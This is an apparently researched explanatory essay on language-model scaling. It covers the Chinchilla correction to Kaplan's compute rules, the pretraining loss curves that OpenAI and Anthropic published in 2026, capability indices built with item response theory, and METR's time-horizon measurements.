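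If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5, and size and text should grow at the same rate. The three methods gave exponents for size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. Ten times the compute should therefore go to a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much text.

DeepMind had recently trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the best model for the same compute would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

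| Test | Gopher (280 billion) | Chinchilla (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, harder reading questions | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| WikiText-103, perplexity (lower is better) | 7.75 | 7.16 |

On MMLU, the smaller model did better in 51 subjects and worse in 4. Its overall score exceeded the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023, more than a year later. It needed about a quarter as much computation to produce each token.

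The comparison is not perfectly controlled, and it includes only two large runs. Chinchilla used a slightly better optimiser and a modified vocabulary. It was also trained on four times as much text, which may have included more of the test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to the perplexity result. But Chinchilla's advantage is broad and large, and Hoffmann and colleagues predicted it before training the model.

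Other groups have since supported this balance between model size and training text. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found that about 20 tokens per parameter was close to the best ratio on a different collection of text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that others have replicated the finding that size and text should grow in equal proportion, but that the best ratio depends on the quality of the text, with better text needing fewer tokens per parameter. The rule minimises only the cost of training. A company that expects many users may do better to train a smaller model on far more text, because the smaller model will be cheaper to run.

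### Dividing one budget by both rules

Gopher used 5.76 × 10^23 operations, or 6,667 petaflop/s-days. The two rules divide this budget very differently.

Kaplan's rule for the best model size is N = 1.3 × 10^9 · C^0.73, where C is the compute a run would need with very small batches. A run with the larger batches that balance speed against efficiency needs twice as much, so C is half the budget, or 3,333 petaflop/s-days. The rule then gives 485 billion parameters. Dividing the full budget, in operations, by 6N gives 198 billion tokens.

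Under the Chinchilla rule, taken as 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N and the budget is 6·N·20N = 120N². Solving for N gives 69 billion parameters, and therefore 1.39 trillion tokens.

| | Kaplan's rule | Gopher as trained | Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 485 billion | 280 billion | 69 billion |
| Tokens | 198 billion | 300 billion | 1.39 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 0.4 | 1.1 | 20 |

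Kaplan's rule gives a model seven times as large as the Chinchilla rule does, trained on a seventh of the text. The disagreement grows with the compute budget. With a hundred times as much compute, Kaplan's rule would give about 14 trillion parameters and 0.7 trillion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule would give about 0.7 trillion parameters and 14 trillion tokens.

### How the balance went wrong

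Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues mainly to the learning rate schedule. Researchers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and much of the final improvement comes when it is low. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for nearly every run, lasting 250,000 steps or about 130 billion tokens. To estimate a model's loss after training on 10 billion tokens, they used the loss partway through the long run, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned to end at 10 billion tokens would have finished with a lower loss.

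This made short training look worse than it was. The effect was strongest at small budgets, where the best runs are short, so the measurements there favoured smaller models trained for longer. The bias was weaker at large budgets, so a line joining the two ends showed the best model size rising too steeply with budget. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the schedule hardly mattered, but they had tested this on fully trained models, and they advised stopping long before that point.

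Two other choices probably contributed as much or more. One was leaving the vocabulary out of the count. A Transformer with 2 layers and vectors of length 128 has about 0.4 million other parameters, but it needs another 6.4 million multiplications per prediction to score all 50,257 possible tokens. Leaving these out makes the smallest models appear to use about a seventeenth of the compute they actually use, but makes little difference for the largest. The other choice was a warm-up period of 3,000 steps at the start of each run, during which the learning rate rises from zero. With their usual batch size, that is 1.6 billion tokens, more than the Chinchilla rule recommends for the entire training of a model with 50 million parameters.

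All three choices distort the results for small models, and many of Kaplan's runs used models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues mostly used models with more than 500 million. Even so, they saw a slight curve in their results and warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size for very large compute budgets.

The mistake wasted a lot of compute. Most of the large language models that companies built in the two years after GPT-3 were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. The largest, Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. By the six-operations rule, training it took about one and a half times as much compute as training Chinchilla. Yet Chinchilla did better on three of the four common-sense tests for which Hoffmann and colleagues gave both models' scores, and it was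 far cheaper to run. GPT-3's training compute would have been better used to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

Kaplan's forecast of the loss was nevertheless good. GPT-3 came out close to the line because it was scaled up in the way the line described. Nobody had made the runs that would have shown another way of scaling to be better. A straight line over seven orders of magnitude is strong evidence that a trend will continue for a while under the same recipe, but weak evidence that the recipe is the right one. Enthusiasts who cited the line as a reason to build trillion-parameter models were inferring more than it supported.

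The correction also removes most of the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found. If text grows as C^0.5 instead of C^0.27, then under the law for text the loss can fall as about C^(−0.048), which is almost the rate predicted by the law for compute. A laboratory that kept following the old advice would probably have seen its returns shrink for lack of text, and could easily have concluded that language models had reached their limit.

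### Why steady returns were hard to find

Making a network twice as large is an easy experiment, and many people had tried it before 2017. They mostly failed to find steady returns because at least five things have to be good enough at the same time:

- The objective must leave more to learn. A label on an ImageNet photograph carries at most about 10 bits, and a network can often choose the right one without understanding much of the picture. Predicting the next token of varied text gets harder to improve on but does not run out in the same way.
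- The data must be plentiful and must contain patterns of many degrees of rarity, so that a better model always has something new to pick up. Penn Treebank was too small for this.
- The architecture must be able to represent those patterns, and must remain trainable as it grows. The old LSTM could make little use of distant words.
- The optimiser and its settings must suit the scale. Baidu's word models left the power law until the researchers changed the batch size and learning rate, and Big Transfer's networks looked finished when they needed months more training.
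- The hardware and software must be able to carry out the run. Memory limits stopped Hestness and colleagues, and an error in the code that hardly matters in a small model can ruin a large one.

If any one of these falls short, the curve flattens, and it looks much the same whichever one is the cause. A researcher who fixed the data but kept an unsuitable architecture would still have seen a plateau, as would one who fixed the architecture but not the data. Until about 2018, few people had all five in place, so most attempts to test scaling had discouraging results.

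Scaling can be smooth even when conditions are not ideal. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues found smooth power laws with LSTMs, modest datasets and imperfect settings. A weakness in one part of the setup may only make the slope shallower, or stop the gains after a few more doublings.

This explanation can also be too convenient, because a believer in scaling can blame any plateau on an inadequacy in one of the five, and then no result would count against the belief. The explanation is worth accepting when someone identifies the weak part, changes it and sees the curve fall again, as happened with Instagram's photographs, the Transformer and Chinchilla's longer training. Even then, the curve measures loss on a particular kind of text. A model can get steadily better at predicting web pages while improving only slowly at something they rarely contain, such as new mathematics.

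## OpenAI's pretraining loss from 2022 to 2026

The scaling laws predict that a language model's loss will keep falling if its developer keeps adding compute and text in the right proportions. But the leading companies largely stopped publishing the measurements needed to test this on their biggest models. When people began saying in late 2024 that the gains from pretraining had run out, outsiders could judge the claim only from leaks, prices and test scores. OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses two years later.

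### The claims of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Apart from Sutskever, the sources were mostly unnamed people describing how good unreleased models seemed inside the companies. Those impressions depended on what people there had hoped for as well as on what pretraining had achieved.

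The next month, in a talk at the NeurIPS conference, Sutskever said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on. He was making a forecast about the supply of text, and gave no date or measurement of loss. Estimates of the remaining text support his concern, but a coming shortage is not evidence that models had already stopped improving.

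OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its output cost about 15 times as much as GPT-4o's. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* estimated from that price that GPT-4.5 was roughly five times as large as GPT-4o. Its benchmark results were relatively weak, and the much cheaper GPT-4.1 soon beat it on most tests. OpenAI then announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers. These events made it easy to conclude that making models larger was no longer worthwhile.

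That was a fair judgement of the product, but OpenAI's researchers measured pretraining differently. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, they distrusted public tests because the same questions often appear in training data taken from the internet. Instead, they measured the model's loss on internal data kept out of training, such as the company's own code.

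### The loss of thirteen base models

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of OpenAI's code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A base model is the result of pretraining, before reinforcement learning and other later stages. Pachocki proposed that companies use this loss to set common limits on how fast they advance.

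Several of the values appear in two Chinese reports, 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The perplexities in the last column follow from the losses.

| Model | Released | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
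| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| internal model | unreleased, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

The losses are low because code is much more predictable than prose. Between GPT-4 and o3, released two years apart, the loss fell by only about 0.008. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it had still hardly moved by GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4. The loss started falling again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5's loss was close to GPT-4.5's. By the end of the year, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was far below both.

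GPT-4.5 is the exception in the flat stretch. Its loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, more than three times the total improvement from GPT-4 to o3. It had the best pretraining result of any model OpenAI released in those three years, although many people took it as proof that pretraining had stopped working.

Not all the other flat points are separate attempts to lower the loss. GPT-4o and o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, have practically the same loss. The AI Futures Project had already guessed that o1 was GPT-4o with further training, based on prices and how recent each model's knowledge was. The pretraining losses of products built on one base model will form a flat line, even if a larger run might have reached a lower loss.

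### How sharp the break was

The evaluator METR fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the internal model. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR also gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

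The slope of 0.022 is an average over two different periods. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which were released at most fifteen months apart, so it was falling by at least 0.06 a year. It then hardly fell for most of the next three years. The speed-up in 2026 is much more than sevenfold compared with that stall, but less than threefold compared with the earlier period.

Extending the line from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4 to November 2026 gives a loss of 0.68 or lower, well below GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. Two points are too few to establish a trend, and a power law would flatten on this kind of plot anyway. Still, the figures are compatible with OpenAI making up for an earlier slowdown, as well as with it progressing faster than ever before.

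### Whether the measurement is at fault

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but pointed out that the test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens.

A small test set makes each loss less certain, but OpenAI scored every model on the same code. If that code is unusually easy, it is easy for all of them, so much of the error cancels when we compare two models. The difference of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 could well be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain a fall as large as 0.14.

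GPT-4o uses a newer tokeniser than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with about twice as many possible tokens, so it can usually cover the same text with fewer of them. If it needs 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before will have a loss per token about 5% higher, because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be equivalent to about 0.86 on the old scale, and pretraining would have improved noticeably between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The 5% is only an illustration, and OpenAI may have already corrected for the change in tokeniser.

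A change of tokeniser is unlikely to explain the drop in loss from 0.904 to 0.761 in 2026. If prediction hadn't improved, OpenAI would have needed a new tokeniser that splits the same code into 19% more tokens. Developers generally want fewer tokens, since each one takes compute to process.

A third possible distortion comes from the learning rate schedule, which had already skewed the results of the 2020 scaling-law study. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a developer could make the loss look worse without harming the finished product, either by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by adding other training objectives. Some of OpenAI's base models could therefore have been better than their losses suggest. Nobody has shown that this happened,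 and it would explain the break only if practice had changed consistently in early 2026.

Measurement problems could thus have hidden some progress before 2026, but they probably account for little of the fall afterwards.

### More code in the training data

Ord also objected that OpenAI measured the loss on code, while newer models train with more emphasis on code. Doubling the share of code in the training text would probably lower the loss on this test even if the model became no better at predicting anything else. Researchers had the same kind of doubt about ImageNet, where the best networks had partly learned the labellers' habits.

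Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on this. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured their base models' losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written too recently for any of the models to have trained on it, and adjusted for differences between their tokenisers. The losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his main result, how much models improve at a given loss, was much the same whichever kind he used.

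This makes it less likely that a fall in the loss on code reflects improvement only on code. But the losses on individual datasets agreed less closely, and OpenAI's test is one dataset from one company. None of the 19 models came from OpenAI's unpublished line of base models, so a shift towards code at OpenAI could still account for part of the drop.

If OpenAI found better text of every kind, that would be a real improvement. Patel and Han found that better data had saved more compute than better models between 2019 and 2025, at least in small training runs. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) expects some further gains from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include. But we can learn little about the return on compute from progress of this kind.

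### Two years of stored-up gains

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests the simplest explanation for the timing as a null hypothesis. On this account, OpenAI tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept acquiring chips. When it solved the problems with large runs, it could use the accumulated improvements and chips together.

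The evidence is public but indirect. Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, close to METR's break, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Before then, industry analysts had reported that OpenAI was having trouble scaling up. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model that shares its pretraining, came five or six months after Spud. The largest training runs take perhaps three or four months, so there was time to scale up again.

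*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how such a backlog would build up if companies agreed not to train models below a certain loss. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms, but nobody would use them in a leading model. If the agreement ended or a company broke it, progress would be very fast for a while and might return to near the original trend. A technical failure at one company would affect that company in the same way as an agreement.

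GPT-4.5 doesn't quite fit the idea that OpenAI could not scale up, because the company produced it in February 2025 with a clearly lower loss. Perhaps OpenAI could train a very large model but could not make it cheap enough to sell or to use as the basis for further training. The AI Futures Project thought in 2025 that OpenAI was keeping scarce chips for other purposes and had priced GPT-4.5 partly to discourage use. gw does not claim to know that the stored-up-gains account is right.

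If OpenAI has been catching up by using a backlog of old research and spare chips, its loss should fall more slowly once that backlog runs out. There is no slowdown yet in the internal model of November 2026, whose loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's. But this drop could be the last of the catch-up, and one more data point is not enough to tell whether the explanation is right.

### Help from AI systems

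Another explanation is that AI systems had begun to speed up the research that improves them. 虎嗅网 reports that some people who worked on pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said that the key insight came from discussions with Codex, and another said that an idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change. OpenAI also found that in October 2026 its agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March.

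These are plausible reports from people in a position to know, but they don't measure how much sooner the improvements arrived. A researcher who had an idea while working with Codex might, without it, never have had the idea or might have had it a week later with a colleague.

The dates also fit poorly with AI assistance as the cause of the break itself. A model released in February or March 2026 had already finished pretraining, so the research behind it dates mostly from 2025. Agents were weaker then than in March 2026, when they still failed at three-quarters of those tasks. AI assistance is more likely to explain the later part of the fall, up to GPT-6.2 Astra. Pachocki expects the largest effect to come later still, and thinks deep-learning research could see an avalanche of advances, possibly around 2027.

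Both explanations can be true. A backlog probably explains why the loss started falling when it did, and AI help may have kept it falling. But they lead to opposite forecasts for 2027, because a backlog gets used up, while research assistants that improve with each model could keep the loss falling or make it fall faster.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's losses. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that the two companies use different test data and units, so one can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. The table uses the values reported by 机器之心.

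| Claude model | Date | Loss (Anthropic's scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
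| internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Claude 1 and GPT-4 came out in the same month, so we can compare how much of each company's later progress had happened by early 2025. From Claude 1 to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.076, and 45% of that fall had come by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.149. GPT-4.5 was 23% of the way through that fall, and o3's base model only 5%.

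Anthropic's loss therefore fell steadily for much of the time that OpenAI's was flat. Both companies had access to the same public internet and much the same published research, so if pretraining in general had reached a limit in 2023, Anthropic should have reached it too. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's loss stayed flat mostly for reasons specific to OpenAI, and it supports the account of a failed scale-up.

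Anthropic's pretraining loss also barely changed over eight months, across three successive Sonnet models. These models may well have shared most of their pretraining, as GPT-4o and o1 seem to have done. Anthropic's capability scores rose over the same months, so its customers would not have noticed any pause.

The acceleration in 2026 is weaker at Anthropic. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by 0.025 in the seven months from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November 2026. That is 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. But the comparison mixes release dates with the dates of unreleased models. In August, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, about the same as Fable 5.2. If we count only released models, the fall after April is half as large, at 0.013, and much of the acceleration disappears.

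METR reached a similar view in an update, which Techkoll summarises. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 and Anthropic's was not.

### Loss against date and loss against compute

Both companies plotted loss against date, which doesn't itself affect loss. Compute, text, architecture and training methods all change together from one release to the next, at a pace that depends on budgets and business plans.

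Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, welcomed OpenAI's figures as support for his view that pretraining had never plateaued, but added that he would "still love to see the same plot with training FLOPs on the x-axis". Without that plot, the figures don't establish the claim in his title, because they show OpenAI's ordinary releases barely improving for three years and then improving a lot. Only a plot against compute could show whether pretraining would have kept improving the models during those years.

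OpenAI published such a plot in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It showed loss on the company's own code against compute for a series of much smaller models trained in the same way. A curve fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI has good reason to keep making these forecasts before expensive training runs, so the data that would answer Raschka probably exist.

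Without them, it is hard to convert even a known change in loss into a change in compute. Suppose the removable part of the loss on code shrinks with an exponent of 0.05, the value Kaplan and colleagues found for web text in 2020. The table shows how much more compute, at constant efficiency, would produce two of the drops in loss on OpenAI's chart, for three guesses at the irreducible loss.

| Irreducible loss | GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra |
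|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 times | 31 times |
| 0.3 | 2.6 times | 220 times |
| 0.5 | 4.2 times | 6,200 times |

If the loss has no floor, GPT-4.5's improvement was equivalent to less than doubling the compute, which is poor for a model perhaps five times as large. The improvement was about what one might hope for from enlarging the model alone if the floor is 0.5. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the problems with his own proposal. The exponent for code is also unknown, and a larger one would make all these figures smaller.

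The last column also cannot be a literal account of what OpenAI did, because better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given loss. Some unknown part of the 31-fold, 220-fold or 6,200-fold gain therefore came from efficiency. A chart against date would look the same whether the whole gain came from more chips or from better methods.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on the day of Kaplan's post that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 operations, and in many cases much less. The AI Futures Project's estimates imply that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10^25, so most of the 2026 Claude models would have used at most five times as much. Epoch AI estimates that compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, which would have multiplied it by 125 over those three years.

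Kaplan concludes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. If that is right, Anthropic's curve mainly reflects rising efficiency and does not prove that using more compute on each model works. Compute still matters, and Kaplan also calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Experiments, generated training data and reinforcement learning all use a great deal of it, and the compute figure for a single training run can omit much of that use.

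McCandlish's statement is a company's account of its own models, and it gives no figure for any single model. California and New York both use 10^26 operations as a threshold for their rules on frontier models, so a company below it might want to advertise that to avoid the rules. But Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10^25, which would cover more of its own models, and this makes the statement easier to believe.

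The 2026 chart shows performance against date but leaves out compute, whereas OpenAI's 2018 chart, which Piekniewski misread, showed compute against date but left out performance. If gw is right, OpenAI did not sustain an increase in the scale of its pretraining during the flat stretch. A reader who assumes that OpenAI's compute kept rising, as the industry's did, may conclude that the returns to compute had vanished. Similarly, ImageNet's training set had stayed the same size while people wondered why larger networks no longer helped.

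The reports of November 2024 now look fairly accurate. Their sources were describing real trouble at OpenAI, and the loss of its ordinary models stayed flat for another year. OpenAI did try to scale up, and two years of trying without success shows that it met a real obstacle. But the obstacle was in carrying out the runs, and people who announced the end of pretraining treated it as a limit on what the runs could achieve.

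It is still unclear whether Sutskever was right that the limited supply of text would end pretraining "as we know it". The drop in loss in 2026 shows that pretraining could still improve, but neither company has disclosed how much text it trained its new models on, how often it repeated that text or how much of it other models generated. If other models generated a large share, that would fit his prediction.

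## Capability scores that rose while pretraining loss stood still

OpenAI's models improved greatly between early 2023 and late 2025, although their pretraining loss hardly moved. In his December 2026 reply to Pachocki, Kaplan compared several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists his figures. The last column of the table gives the scores and error ranges from Epoch AI's public index.

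| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279, on Anthropic's scale | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | about the same | 133 | 134 (129–139) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about the same | 140 | 142 (138–143) |

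On Anthropic's index, o1 scores 15.5 points above GPT-4o and o3 scores 22 above, with practically the same loss. Scores rose 10 points across the three Sonnet models in eight months, also without a lower loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but only the third-best score. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) points out that GPT-4.5 would have been the first to hit a limit based on loss alone, ahead of the more capable o3.

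Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks that outsiders can't inspect, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI. But Epoch AI ranks the seven models in the same order, and its scores differ from Anthropic's by at most about 2 points.

Lower loss still helped. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the fairest pair for judging pretraining because neither reasons at length before answering. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's internal model of November 2026 also had a lower loss and a clearly higher score than Fable 5.2.

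### What happens after pretraining

Pretraining loss measures only the base model, so later training cannot change it. In reinforcement learning on a mathematics problem, the model writes many solutions and a program checks the answers. The training algorithm then makes the steps in successful solutions more likely. Models trained this way learn to write out long workings, check them and try another approach when one fails. Each token of working also adds a round of computation, so the model can use far more computation on a hard question than on an easy one.

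o1 was probably GPT-4o with further training, which makes the two close to a controlled comparison. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Some of it also came from the extra computation o3 uses for each answer, which customers have to pay for. Without that computation, even recent models manage only short tasks. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without any written reasoning. GPT-5.5 was right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes.

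Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining. This may be slightly too strong, because the change of tokeniser could have hidden some progress in pretraining, but the main point holds. Someone with only the loss curve would have seen a plateau during some of the fastest improvement so far in mathematics and programming.

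### How a capability index works

Benchmarks wear out. A test that separated the models of 2022 is too easy for those of 2026, and today's tests would have given nearly every model of 2022 a score close to zero. To compare models from different years, Epoch AI and Anthropic use item response theory, a statistical method developed for examinations in which different students answer different questions. Every model gets a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is:

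score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s·(C − D)))

A program then searches for the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the known scores. The table shows how this works for two invented tests, both with a slope of 1.

| Model's capability | Older test (difficulty 0) | Newer test (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% |

The three models are equally far apart in capability. On the older test, though, the first gap is 45 points and the second less than 5, so progress seems to have nearly stopped. The newer test shows the second gap clearly. Because the middle model took both tests, its scores link them, and all three models can go on one scale even if the other two never took the same test. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method can estimate a score from any subset of the benchmarks. Developers can therefore drop saturated tests and add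 harder ones without restarting the index.

The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the distance between them. A model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130, and a rise from 110 to 120 need not be as large an improvement as one from 140 to 150. Whether the index follows a straight line or a curve depends partly on the formula used to calculate it.

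The index also reduces uneven abilities to one number. A model that gets much better at mathematics and no better at anything else will score higher, and companies know which benchmarks people watch. The older scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 at 125.8, with a range from 114.6 to 132.7, which is nearly as wide as the gap between the scores of GPT-4o and o3.

This imprecision matters for Epoch AI's main finding that progress has almost doubled in speed. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, but Epoch AI advises caution about scores from before 2023. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, although the fitted date is five months before OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview. In a separate, more direct comparison, Epoch AI found that the best score among reasoning models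 has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. This comparison may still exaggerate the effect of reasoning, since companies have put their best work into reasoning models.

A further analysis by Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works best in these fields because a program can check the answers, so the pattern fits the explanation that reinforcement learning drove the acceleration. But the result may not apply to work that is harder to check. Most of the measures also use similar kinds of tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

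### Time horizons

METR measures progress in a unit that is easier to understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it in three steps:

1. People with relevant experience attempt each software task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of tasks, METR has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate.
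2. Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks the results.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the task length, t.

The curve is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

At p = 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). A model with a one-hour horizon and β = 0.6 would succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably do any one-hour task, and it doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

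By early 2026, the test could barely distinguish the best models from one another, because it had few long tasks and these models completed most of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. A benchmark ceiling usually makes progress look flat, but here it mainly made the estimates very imprecise.

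METR has since added longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already found a tenfold yearly rate, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer grow faster than the rest, but the slowdown had not come by November.

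Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support one complaint in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, that people share the chart as though it showed how soon AI will replace office workers in general.

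### Two checks on the horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. METR's formula assumes that it does, so going from 3 minutes to 30 makes a task harder by as much as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

One analysis used METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, then fitted a flexible curve, rather than a straight line, relating difficulty to the time humans need for the task. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For an AI system, a typical 30-minute task in this collection was hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. A model whose time horizon rose from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than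 one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

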